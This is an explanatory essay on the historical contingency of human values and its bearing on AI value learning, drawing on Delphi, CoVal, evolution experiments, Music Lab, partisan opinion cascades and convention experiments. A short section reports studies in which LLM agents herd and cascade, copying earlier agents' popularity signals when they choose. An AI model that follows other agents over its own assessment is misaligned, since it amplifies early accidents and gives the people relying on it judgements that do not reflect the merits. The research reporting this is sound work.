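# How much human values depend on historical accident, and what that means for AI that learns them

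## What does it mean for values to be historically contingent?

Values are historically contingent to the degree that people would value different things if earlier events had gone differently. This matters for artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems on the moral judgements of living people, and those judgements come from one particular past.

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, for example, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a system called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi predicts the verdict such people would give on a new situation. It outputs "it's good" for "helping a friend", "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child", and "No, we should" for the statement that we should not pay women and men equally. On examples held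 back from training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time.

If the same study were run in a United States whose last three centuries had gone differently, it is hard to imagine the crowdworkers calling it bad to help a friend. But a crowd hired in 1850 might well have given the opposite verdict on equal pay, and it is at least an open question whether every course history could have taken since then would have led to today's verdict. The 92.8% score can't settle that question, because a Delphi trained on labels from a crowd with a different history could match those labels just as well.

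Researchers call this kind of training value learning: an AI infers what people value from their text, choices or ratings. Where the data are choices, the inference needs a model of how people choose. The most common one, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), gives the probability that a person picks option c as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the option, which measures how much the person wants what it is likely to bring, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the person gets closer to picking the best option every time. A learning algorithm infers U from the choices. The formula doesn't include how the person came to have that U. If a lost war or a lucky preacher shifted everyone's preferences two centuries ago, the algorithm will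 recover the shifted preferences, and that result will be correct by the standard it was designed to meet.

Most systems learn from many people at once, so their designers have to combine the judgements. The result is aggregated values, a single ranking or score made from many people's views. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, a project at OpenAI, recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot answers to contested questions, one of which asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In a follow-up study the researchers took the position each participant gave each answer, averaged the positions, and so got one crowd order per question. OpenAI had already used the first round of rankings to propose changes to the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, and adopted some of them, as OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes.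 (The company has since rebuilt the whole document around five values, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).)

Hitzig and colleagues warn that other populations would give different scores. A population with a different history is one such population, but its members cannot be recruited as raters. Averaging the scores of existing raters does remove some accidents. For example, one rater's grudge against economists roughly cancels another's fondness for them. But averaging cannot remove an accident that affected everybody's ancestors. Keeping disagreeing groups separate does not solve this problem either. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) proposes doing so by clustering people with similar value preferences, which preserves the differences among existing people but cannot add the values people would have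 held if history had gone differently.

Whether any of this counts as a fault depends on what the designers want a value-learning system to learn. If they want it to learn people's present preferences, it should include those with accidental origins. If they want it to learn idealised values, the values people would hold if they knew more and had reflected longer, then an accident might be an error to correct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target and argue for norms that the affected people agree on for each AI system's role. Many researchers never choose a target explicitly. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

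### Replaying the tape

The standard image for historical contingency comes from biology. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the past, erasing everything that happened afterwards, and letting it run again. He thought the second run would look nothing like the first. *Pikaia*, the first known chordate and possibly an ancestor of all vertebrates, lived in the early Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago. Many of its contemporaries died out. Gould suspected that survival depended more on chance than on better adaptation, which would have favoured the same animals every time. If so, *Pikaia* could die out in a rerun, and humans might never evolve.

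Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from the same history of life. Unrelated lineages keep evolving similar adaptations, and he took this as evidence that evolution can proceed in many ways but has few possible outcomes, so a replay would change only details. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* recounts his argument.

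A rerun is a real or imagined repeat of a process from the same starting point, in which chance events may turn out differently. Gould's image contains two separate claims about reruns, which the philosopher John Beatty distinguishes in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006). In the unpredictability sense of contingency, the same start can lead to different ends, while in the causal-dependence sense, the end depends on what came before. *Historicity and Explanation* (2019) calls an outcome contingent *per se* in the first sense and contingent *upon* something earlier in the second.

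Beatty uses a marble at the bottom of a bowl as an example of something that is not contingent in the second sense. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, and its position carries no trace of where it began. Whales, by contrast, still carry traces of their history. Like fish, they have no legs because they live in water, but they descend from four-legged animals and still have the remnants of a pelvis. Natural selection made whales and fish similar in form without removing the evidence of their different ancestries.

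Values, too, can be contingent in one sense without the other. If a society's religion in the year 1000 settled its view of moneylending in 1900, whatever happened in between, that view would depend on the past, but every rerun from 1000 would reproduce it. Now suppose two marriage customs work equally well everywhere, and whichever a few prominent families happen to adopt first spreads to everyone. Reruns would differ even from an identical start, and knowing the society's earlier customs would not help predict which one spread. History as people usually tell it is contingent in both senses, as in Beatty's combined definition, where earlier states are necessary, or nearly so, for the outcome but not sufficient for it.

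The distinction also affects what counts as a test. Gould sometimes wrote of replaying from an identical starting point and sometimes of altering an early event slightly and watching the consequences spread. Beatty's later essay *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required* defends the identical version, arguing that an altered start leaves the alteration unexplained. In a rerun from the same point, small differences arise by chance within the process. Experiments that give several isolated groups the same choice take this form, but comparisons between real societies don't, because no two societies began alike.

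### A number for contingency

"Would have been different" can mean slightly different or different beyond recognition. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a measure. Take some feature of the world, such as a law or a custom, and an event that affected it. Let T be the time the feature lasts given the event, and ΔT the part of that time it would have lacked without the event. Then

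contingency = ΔT / T

The measure is 1 if the feature would never have existed without the event, and 0 if the event made no difference to how long the feature lasted.

In an invented example, a campaign wins a ban on a cruel practice, and the ban lasts 200 years. Without the campaign, the ban would have started 50 years later and ended on the same date. The campaign added 50 of the 200 years, so the ban's contingency on the campaign is 25%. To get the campaign's value, the framework multiplies contingency by persistence (T), here 200 years, and by significance, the average value per year over the added time. If each year of the ban is worth one unit, the campaign was worth 1 × 200 × 0.25 = 50 units, one for each added year.

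The result depends on the shared end date. If the late ban would also have lasted 200 years, ΔT and the contingency are both zero, even though slavery would have stayed legal for 50 more years. When the alternative history is uncertain, MacAskill and colleagues use expected durations. Suppose that without the campaign there was an even chance of a ban 50 years late and an even chance of no ban ever. The expected duration without the campaign is then half of 150, or 75 years, so the campaign added 125 expected years and the contingency rises to 62.5%. Whether the abolition of slavery was an accident therefore depends largely on the probability that slavery would never have been banned without the campaign.

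A measure based on duration also misses differences of degree. If parliament would otherwise have passed a ban on the same day, but one worth half as much each year, the formula gives zero. The framework's second version handles such cases by dividing the change in the feature's total value by that total, which gives 50% here. This version seems to fit most values better, since people rarely start from not caring about something at all.

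Both versions measure contingency on one named event, so they quantify Beatty's causal dependence but not unpredictability. Measuring one event at a time can mislead. Suppose five campaigns were under way and any one of them would have been enough to win the ban. The ban's contingency on each campaign is zero, but the ban may depend entirely on whatever made all five possible, such as a cheap printing press. Measuring how much a value would vary across everything that might have happened requires comparing whole reruns of history.

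### Adaptation, chance and history

*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews several decades of evolution experiments with bacteria. One of them, a 1995 experiment by Michael Travisano and colleagues, separated the causes of difference more cleanly than any study of human societies could. Travisano's group began with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had descended from a single clone and then evolved separately on glucose for 2,000 generations. The researchers took one clone from each population, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for another 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose.

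This design splits the outcome into three parts. Adaptation is the change that all 36 populations share, measured by the shift in their overall average. Chance is measured by the differences among three populations founded from the same clone, because they began identical and lived in identical conditions. History is the difference between the twelve families that remains after accounting for chance.

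The clones differed greatly in fitness when they first met maltose. After 1,000 generations, most of that difference had disappeared, despite the populations' different histories. History and chance had a stronger lasting effect on cell size, which is only weakly related to fitness. Blount and colleagues report that later experiments with the same design mostly found the same pattern, with fitness converging while some genetic effects of the past remained. Populations also converge less the longer they have been separated.

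Natural selection made the bacteria converge in fitness, and Blount and colleagues remark that human history has no clear counterpart to it. Values that a group cannot do without may still converge, as fitness did, while matters of etiquette depend on historical accident, as cell size did. But whether anything makes values converge as strongly has to be established separately.

The division into adaptation, chance and history can be applied to human values more safely than the result can. Suppose there were three copies each of the France, Japan and Ethiopia of 1700, and all nine developed until the present. A change in values common to all nine would correspond to adaptation. Differences among the three Japans would be due to chance, and differences between the Japans as a group and the Frances as a group, beyond what chance explains, would be due to history. Because the actual world has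 only one copy of each country, comparing present-day Japan and France cannot by itself show how much of their difference in values was already settled in 1700 and how much is due to chance since then.

### How far back, and how finely described

The date 1700 was arbitrary, and a different date could give a different answer, as one of the twelve *E. coli* populations shows. After more than 31,000 generations, it evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which its species normally cannot do. None of the other eleven has done so, even after 65,000 generations. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations, so Blount and colleagues were able to replay this population's evolution thousands of times from 16 points in its past. The ability evolved again only in replays that began at generation 20,000 or later, apparently because some earlier mutation had made it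 possible by then. Whether citrate use counts as an accident therefore depends on the starting point, since it was very unlikely from the beginning but a real possibility from generation 20,000.

How much values would change should likewise depend on when the rerun starts. If history were rerun from last week, nearly all of them would stay the same. If it were rerun from before the first farms, a great many might change, and if it were rerun from the Cambrian, there might be no one to hold values at all, if Gould was right. Calling a value contingent therefore means little without specifying a starting date.

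It also needs a level of description. The twelve populations accumulated beneficial mutations in many of the same genes, but rarely the same mutation within a gene, so their evolution was repeatable if one compares genes but not if one compares mutations. Beatty discusses a larger case, the *Anolis* lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of the four islands, yet each island has a short-legged lizard that creeps along twigs, a longer-legged one that runs on trunks and on the ground, and two other types suited to other parts of the trees. The islands' evolutionary histories therefore differ in the species they produced, but led to much the same ways of life.

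A value described as broadly as "care for kin" may well recur in nearly every rerun of history that has people in it. The rule that the eldest son inherits the land and his sisters get a dowry is far more specific and could easily fail to recur, even though it might be a way of caring for kin. Any value can look inevitable or contingent depending on how much detail we include in its description. We therefore have to choose the level of detail according to how we will use the answer, and for an AI that learns from ratings, the relevant level is often a fine one. Delphi's raters judged particular acts rather than kindness in general, and OpenAI's participants ranked particular paragraphs about polygyny in Senegal. Historical accident has more room to affect judgments this specific.

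## What happened when a music market was run eight times?

Nobody can rerun three centuries of moral history, but a music market is small enough to rerun. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book before it sold millions of copies. Its success may have been luck, or the book may have been what people wanted. Salganik and Watts (2009) point out in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that only a rerun could show which explanation is right.

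*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, a website where a music market could be run more than once. It offered free songs by 48 unknown bands. The researchers drew the bands at random from a music-hosting site and dropped any that had toured widely or attracted many page views. A student radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of them. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, mostly Americans under 25. Each visitor chose a song from a menu, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and then decided whether to download it. Visitors could repeat this as often as they liked.

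The site assigned every visitor at random to one of nine groups. Visitors in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Visitors in the other eight groups, called worlds, also saw how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All counts began at zero, and visitors didn't know that other worlds existed. Each world had about 700 visitors and the independent group about 1,400. Since the worlds had the same songs and the same kind of people, any difference between their charts had to come from chance, such as who arrived first and what they happened to click on.

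The researchers ran the experiment twice, with new visitors the second time. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In experiment 2, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the eight worlds and a random order in the independent group. The new layout made people follow the crowd more. Salganik and Watts report that in experiment 1, a visitor to one of the worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to whichever song was most popular at the time, compared with 7% for a song of average popularity. In experiment 2, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

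### Working out the unpredictability of a song

Both of the study's measures use market share, a song's downloads divided by all downloads in its world. The first is the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequal the songs' shares are within one world:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S

Here mᵢ is song i's share of downloads, S is the number of songs, and the sums run over every pair of songs. G is 0 if all songs have the same share, and close to 1 if one song gets every download.

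The second measure, U, compares worlds. A song's unpredictability, u, is the difference between its market shares in two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds. U is the average of u over all 48 songs.

We can calculate u by hand from the download counts in *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008). In experiment 1, "This Upcoming Winter" by the band Ember Sky got 10 downloads in world 2, 18 in world 3 and 40 in world 4. An average world had about 828 downloads, so the song's shares were roughly 1.2%, 2.2% and 4.8%. The differences between the three pairs of worlds are 1.0, 2.6 and 3.6 percentage points. Their average is 2.4 points, so u = 0.024. Over all eight worlds, u is about 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points, which is large when the average song has a share of only 2.1%.

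Some of this difference would have appeared even if nobody had seen the counts, because any 700 visitors are a sample. For a song with about this many downloads, chance alone would separate two worlds by five or six downloads on average, and the actual average was 13. To find the baseline for all songs, Salganik and colleagues made the independent group twice as large as a world, so that they could split it randomly into two world-sized halves. They computed U for the halves and repeated the process 1,000 times.

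Ember Sky's share averaged 2.8% over the eight worlds, the same as its share in the independent group. The accidents cancelled out across the eight worlds, but they can't do so for a band in a real market, which runs only once.

### More influence, less predictable hits

Inequality rose with social influence. In experiment 1, the Gini coefficient was 0.24 in the independent group and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds. In experiment 2, it was 0.19 in the independent group and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the worlds. Every world in experiment 2 was therefore more unequal than any world in experiment 1. Salganik and Watts compare the increase between the two experiments to the difference in income inequality between France and Nigeria.

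Unpredictability (U) was also clearly higher in the worlds than in the independent group in both experiments. It was about 50% higher in experiment 2's worlds than in experiment 1's, though this result is less secure (p ≈ 0.06, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance).

The charts were far from random, however. The songs with the most intrinsic appeal, measured by downloads when people couldn't see others' choices, rarely did badly, and those with the least rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible. One song came first in one world and 40th in another, as Salganik recalled in Princeton University's *Web of possibilities* (2008).

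Knowing the intrinsic appeal of every song reduces the error in predicting market shares in experiment 2 by only 16%. If someone guesses that all 48 songs in a world get equal shares, their errors add up to 0.77 on average. If they instead use the shares from the independent group, which measure intrinsic appeal, the total falls to 0.65.

It would be natural to conclude that people came to like whatever was popular, but the data fit a simpler explanation. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, describe a model that Krumme and colleagues built from the Music Lab data. In this model, a visitor first chooses a song to try, with probability

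P(i) ∝ vᵢ · (aᵢ + dᵢ)

where vᵢ is how visible the song's position on the page is, aᵢ is how much its name attracts people, and dᵢ is its number of downloads so far. Having heard the song, the visitor downloads it with a probability that depends only on the song. If two equally visible songs both have a = 10, and one has 10 downloads while the other has none, the next visitor is twice as likely to try the first. More trials bring more downloads, and these bring more trials, without anyone's taste having changed.

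Ember Sky's counts are consistent with this. Its listens ranged from 48 to 124 between worlds. The share of listens that led to a download ranged from 21% to 40%, but with counts this small, chance could account for that variation. An AI that learned people's tastes from download counts would therefore learn many effects of accident, which it could mostly avoid by learning from downloads per listen. We rarely have data like downloads per listen for moral values, since few people try several moralities and tell us how they compare.

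### False counts and a different crowd

In *Leading the Herd astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts created an early accident to test how large an effect it could have. They inverted an existing download ranking so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. "It Does What Its Told" by Go Mordecai started with 10 downloads in the world that kept the true counts and 31 in the two inverted worlds. The study had 12,207 participants, 9,996 of whom arrived after the inversion.

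For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. Van de Rijt examines this kind of self-correction in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. Salganik also counts fewer new downloads in the inverted worlds, about 2,200 in each compared with 2,898 in the world with true counts, although all three had about 2,000 visitors. People in the inverted worlds listened to fewer songs and downloaded a smaller proportion of those they heard, presumably because the false ranking had sent them to worse ones.

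American teenagers might be unusually eager to copy each other, so Salganik and Watts repeated experiment 2 with a different crowd. They emailed people who had taken part in an unrelated online study, and 2,930 joined. Of these, 63% were 25 or older, compared with 10% in experiment 2, and 38% were women, compared with 74%. The new participants listened to twice as many songs and liked them less. They also had different favourites, and the correlation between the two crowds' measures of the songs' intrinsic appeal was only 0.37.

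Social influence again raised both inequality and unpredictability. Inequality reached about the same level as in experiment 2, while unpredictability was lower, perhaps because people who try more songs are less likely to miss a good one. The comparison of unpredictability is weak, though, because the repeat had only two worlds with visible counts, so U could be calculated from only one pair.

Between experiment 2 and the repeat with an older crowd, the winners changed more than the amount of inequality did. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of experiment 2, but the older crowd ranked it sixth in one world and fifth in the other. Changing the display between experiments 1 and 2 had made the market much more unequal but had little effect on the songs' ranks averaged over worlds, which had a correlation of 0.93. Changing the people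 had a larger effect on the ranks, and the correlation between experiment 2 and the repeat was 0.52.

In the terms used for Travisano's bacteria, differences among worlds with the same kind of visitor are due to chance, and differences between the two crowds are due to history. Together, chance and history made one crowd's charts almost useless for predicting the other's. Compared with guessing that all songs would do equally well, using a chart from one crowd to predict a chart from the other reduced the error by 2% in one direction and increased it by 3% in the other. Salganik and Watts call these figures purely suggestive. If they hold more widely, one society's customs could be a poor guide to what another would adopt, even if both chose from the same options.

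### How much depends on the display?

In experiment 2, popular songs had higher download counts and also appeared higher on the page, and people tend to click on whatever is at the top. In experiments by Lerman and Hogg, which Abeliuk and colleagues review, seeing others' choices affected popularity only about half as much as position did. Some of the extra inequality may therefore have come from the songs' positions rather than from respect for the crowd's opinion. That effect was still path dependent, because earlier visitors had determined the order of the list.

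Abeliuk and colleagues then asked whether a better display could make the outcome more predictable. They showed 1,621 people a list of ten science stories, and each person could read one and recommend it. They divided the people into 16 worlds of about 100, with four worlds for each of four displays. One display put the stories in random order and another ranked them by number of recommendations, with bars showing how popular each was. The other two ranked them by the proportion of readers who had recommended them, one with the bars and one without.

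Ranking by popularity gave the least predictable results, and a different story won in each of its four worlds. In two of them, the winner was the first story anyone recommended. When Abeliuk and colleagues kept the bars but ranked the stories by the proportion of readers who recommended them, unpredictability (U) fell significantly, and only two stories, similar in quality, won across the four worlds. The researchers conclude that social influence does not have to make a market unpredictable.

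That conclusion seems too strong to apply to history. The researchers pooled data from all 16 worlds to calculate the proportion of readers who recommended each story, then used the same ranking in every world that ranked stories by that proportion. This would make those worlds more alike whatever the readers thought. It also uses information that no real society has, as Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge, because a society cannot know how its customs fared in reruns of its past.

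Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, ran a similar experiment with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals instead of songs. Their 549 voters, spread over 16 worlds, could also add new animals. Visible vote counts again increased inequality, and U rose from about 0.016 to about 0.026, whether the animals appeared in a list or in a cloud with the popular ones drawn larger. The rise in U needs some caution, because the sample was about half the planned size and the researchers changed their planned calculation of U. Most worlds came to favour animals with heads, eyes and noses. A few worlds, all of them ones where voters could see each other's votes, moved towards eyeless, headless creatures that live under water.

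A 2018 experiment by Antenore and colleagues, which Epstein and colleagues discuss, found no effect of social influence. People in a supervised computer room chose among just ten songs and had time to hear them all, so they didn't need others' choices to help them decide where to start. This fits Krumme's model, in which influence works by changing what people try. It also suggests that accidents should matter most where there are many options and each takes a long time to try, which seems true of moralities and religions.

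### AI agents in place of listeners

*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) ran a version of the experiment with AI agents instead of people. The agents chose which academic papers to select, and some could see how often earlier agents in their community had selected each paper. In 20 communities of ten agents each, the researchers also gave randomly chosen papers a head start, and this advantage redirected later choices.

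*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) stays closer to Music Lab. For each language model, it compares 16 worlds with visible popularity to one independent world, under both weak and strong influence. Among other differences from the original, the agents recommend items instead of downloading them, and each makes a fixed number of selections, whereas people could sample as many songs as they wanted. The study finds that the agents herd. Replacing human raters with AI raters would therefore not be enough to remove the effects of early accidents, at least if the raters could see each other's ratings.

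### From songs to values

Music Lab shows that when people can see each other's choices, groups that begin alike can end up with different favourites. It is much harder to say how far this applies to values. The researchers made sure nobody knew the songs, whereas people learn most of their values in childhood and already hold them when they meet other people's. Nothing was at stake in choosing a song, either, and the median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none. Researchers have since run the same design with political opinions.

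Some of these differences should make accident matter less for values than it did for songs, and others should make it matter more. Someone who has to live with a rule for decades has more reason to examine it than a teenager has to examine a free download, and that should favour the better rule. But people also punish each other for breaking rules, whereas nobody punished visitors for ignoring the download counts. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where people see advertising and talk to their friends. *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected* (Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg, 2025), a study of Spotify listeners, supports the idea that influence can lead people to adopt things other than what they initially liked, though it observed only the one history that happened.

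The experiment also recorded only what people chose on a single visit, so it can't show whether they came to care about what they chose. If a visitor downloaded a song because it was at the top of the list, we don't know whether it was still a favourite a year later or soon forgotten. This matters a great deal for values, since a custom that people follow only because others do might disappear once they learn of an alternative, whereas one they have come to love would probably survive.

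In the supplement to their 2006 paper, Salganik and colleagues predicted that if the songs had been more similar in quality, the outcomes would have been less unequal but even less predictable. This prediction may apply to history better than the experiment's numbers do. By the same reasoning, reruns of history should differ most where the options are about equally good, as with the two marriage customs imagined earlier.

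But people judge which options are equally good with the tastes they already have. A song's intrinsic appeal in Music Lab was how much the independent group liked it, and that group was largely young Americans in 2004 and 2005 who had grown up hearing much the same music. The older crowd had different favourites, which shows how much the measure depends on who is asked. All eight worlds started with the young listeners' tastes, so the differences between them come only from accidents that happened after the website opened. A rerun from 1700 could also have changed people's tastes, and therefore which songs counted as good.

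## Do opinions and norms vary between runs too?

In the United States, people's beliefs about sex help predict their beliefs about the size of the army, and the psychologist Steven Pinker once asked why. An underlying ideology might shape both beliefs. But the pairing could also be an accident, if a few people in each party happened to take a side early and everyone else followed them. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, using Music Lab's design with political opinions in place of songs.

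The researchers recruited 4,581 people for two experiments, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and randomly assigned the participants in each to ten worlds. Both experiments used the same 20 statements, on subjects such as robot lawyers, gas engines and licensed jurors. The researchers pretested statements to find ones on which people had weak opinions and the parties differed little, much as Music Lab had used unknown bands.

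In eight of the worlds, the colour of each statement showed participants which party had so far been more likely to agree with it: blue for Democrats, red for Republicans, and purple if the parties were level. In the other two worlds, the controls, every statement was always purple. Participants then said whether they agreed, "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican", and their answers could change the colour that the next person in their world saw. They never learned how large a party's lead was.

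### How the parties swapped sides

The first experiment was a plain survey of 2,271 people, or about 230 per world. In the control worlds, 51% of answers matched the majority of earlier participants from the same party, which is close to chance. In the eight worlds with visible colours, 62% did.

This modest influence was enough to divide the parties. Macy and colleagues measured the gap as the share of Democrats who agreed with a statement minus the share of Republicans who did. Among people who identified strongly with their party, the average size of the gap was about 10 percentage points in the control worlds and 29 points in the others. The parties did not differ significantly on any statement in either control world. In world 3, majorities of the two parties took opposite sides on six statements. Most Republicans agreed with the statements about great books, obedience and gas engines,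 and most Democrats agreed with those about robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty. A commentator who knew only world 3 could probably have explained most of this as tradition against progress, though group loyalty would have been harder to fit.

The other worlds would have required other explanations. In world 7, most Democrats agreed with a statement about students' character and most Republicans disagreed, but in four other worlds it was the other way round. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more likely to agree in some worlds and Republicans in others. When Macy and colleagues compared the worlds two at a time, the party more likely to agree differed in 49% of comparisons, about the 50% expected by chance.

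The figure of 13 must leave out some reversals, presumably those small enough to be due to chance. Eight worlds make 28 pairs, and at most 16 of those pairs can disagree about a statement, when the worlds split four against four. For the overall rate to reach 49%, at least 18 of the 20 statements must have changed sides in some world. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data and counted every lead, however small. On 19 of the 20 statements, the party less favourable in the control worlds ended up ahead in at least one of the eight others.

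### Ten early answers against intrinsic appeal

Macy and colleagues then tested two predictors of which side each party would end up on. The first was intrinsic appeal, which they measured by the gap between the parties in the control worlds. The second was the gap among the first ten people to answer in each world. This early gap correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later, and still at 0.65 when the researchers left the first 100 people out of the later group. Intrinsic appeal correlated at only 0.18.

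The last number, 0.18, may not be a correlation. When the article compares the two experiments, it gives what seems to be the same correlation as 0.43, without explaining the difference. Since 0.43 squared is about 0.18, the lower figure may be the proportion of variation that intrinsic appeal explains. In that case, intrinsic appeal explains about 18% of the variation in later gaps, and the first ten answers explain about 45% (0.67 squared). If 0.18 is the correlation, intrinsic appeal explains only 3%. The first ten answers explain more of the variation in either case.

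The first ten people in a world did not answer independently. The second could already see a colour that depended on the first person's answer, so by the tenth answer the parties may have been following each other for some time. The correlation of 0.67 shows that a world's course was largely set early on, perhaps by fewer than ten people.

In the second experiment, 2,310 participants played a game in which they could win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement in a separate survey. They saw the same colours as before, but now they had to choose the best explanation for their party's position (ideology, history or popularity), then make their prediction, and then give their own opinion. The researchers expected the prize to strengthen social influence.

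The prediction and explanation tasks seem to have weakened the influence of earlier answers. In 38% of predictions, participants went against the party split they had just seen, and their own opinions then tended to follow their predictions. The outcome now correlated at 0.69 with intrinsic appeal and at only 0.42 with the first ten answers. Macy and colleagues think the explanation task drew people's attention away from what others had answered and towards how the statement itself might appeal to each party. The prize may have had the same effect, since it depended on a separate survey that accidents in the participant's own world would not have affected.

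The parties still divided, and the outcomes were still unpredictable, though less so than in the survey. So what people did just before answering could determine whether their opinions on the same 20 statements depended mostly on accident or mostly on the statements' appeal. This makes it hard to call any opinion contingent without describing how people come to hold it. The result is also mildly encouraging, because people in real societies do sometimes ask why their side holds a view before they adopt it.

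### Who holds a view, and how many

In Music Lab, the visible counts mainly changed which songs people tried. In the political experiment, participants didn't choose which statements to look at, so the colours changed their answers directly. It's less clear whether the colours changed anyone's mind, because the question reminded people of their party, and agreeing "as a Democrat" may have been a way to show loyalty to other Democrats.

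The gap between the parties also measures who holds a view rather than how many people do. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree with a statement in one world, and the figures are reversed in another. Overall support is 50% in both worlds, so an AI that learned from the average of everyone's answers would learn the same score from each. But in 40% of the comparisons between worlds, the majority changed in one party, and overall support would have changed too unless the other party moved the opposite way.

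An AI that learned how opinions correlate would be more affected by accident. The 20 statements form 190 pairs, 129 of which were significantly correlated in at least one of the eight worlds. In worlds 3 and 10, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to think life would be better in 100 years, while in world 8 they were more likely to think so. On average, the correlations in one world explained only 3% of the variation in the correlations in another. Clustering people by their value preferences, as proposed to keep disagreeing groups separate, would therefore produce quite different groups in different worlds. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* describes how such chance correlations can also grow outside the laboratory, because people tend to associate with others like themselves.

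A survey would not reveal any of this. Macy and colleagues point out that one sample's answers can predict those of another sample from the same population very well, but fail to predict the answers of a second population that began exactly like the first. Delphi's 92.8% score has the same limitation.

The experiment probably understates social influence in one respect, because participants could not argue with each other and no newspapers or campaigns reinforced the early leads. But it probably also overstates that influence, because participants saw only which party was ahead. A one-point lead looked the same as a fifty-point lead, which made small leads easier to keep. Macy and colleagues chose this display deliberately, and they found no sign that the worlds were becoming more alike over time. The worlds might still have converged eventually, and there is a wider dispute about how long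 the effects of early accidents last.

### Conventions that nobody planned

Someone who disagrees with their party about robot lawyers loses very little. With norms, people often gain by doing what others do and lose out if they don't. The simplest case is a convention, such as a name for a thing, where choosing the same option matters more than which option people choose.

In Centola and Baronchelli's *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015), groups of 24 people had to name a picture of a face. In each round, the players met in pairs and each typed a name without seeing their partner's. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. The players didn't know how large the group was and had no reason to care whether the whole group agreed.

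When players could meet anyone in their group, every group settled on a single name, usually by about round 22, but no group did so within 25 rounds when each player could meet only four fixed neighbours. Several names remained in use in those groups, and on average only about a third of the players used the most popular one. Groups of 48 showed the same contrast. Whether a society ends up with one convention or several therefore depends partly on who meets whom, which in history may have depended on a mountain range or a trade route.

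The convention that wins can also depend on which people meet. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) gave pairs of people a colour-matching game that researchers had earlier tried with baboons. Each pair developed an arbitrary ranking of the colours and used it to choose whenever two colours appeared. They kept to their ranking even when they could see each other's screens, though looking might have been easier. When an experienced player started again with a newcomer, the new pair formed a different convention but formed it faster, so the experienced player seems to have kept some skill at forming conventions.

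### How many people does it take to overturn one?

Once a group has a convention, each member does best by following it. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a minority could still change it. Ten groups, with 194 people in all, first agreed on a name for a face, again with payments for matching. Confederates then joined the groups and kept using a different name whatever the others did.

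The researchers compared the groups in five pairs. In each pair, confederates made up less than a quarter of one group and at least a quarter of the other. By the end, an average of only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name in the groups below a quarter, compared with between 72% and 100% in the other groups. In one pair, the group that adopted the new name had just one more confederate than the group that didn't.

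A simple model explains why the change is so abrupt. Each player remembers the last dozen or so encounters and uses whichever name would have matched most of them. If 15% of a large group are committed to the new name and everyone else uses the old one, the chance that at least seven of a player's last twelve partners used the new name is about 0.07%. If 25% are committed, the chance is about 1.4%, roughly twenty times higher. Every player who switches makes the new name more common, which makes others more likely to switch. Unless the committed share is above the tipping point, players who have switched drift back before enough others join them. For large populations, the model puts the tipping point at 24.3%.

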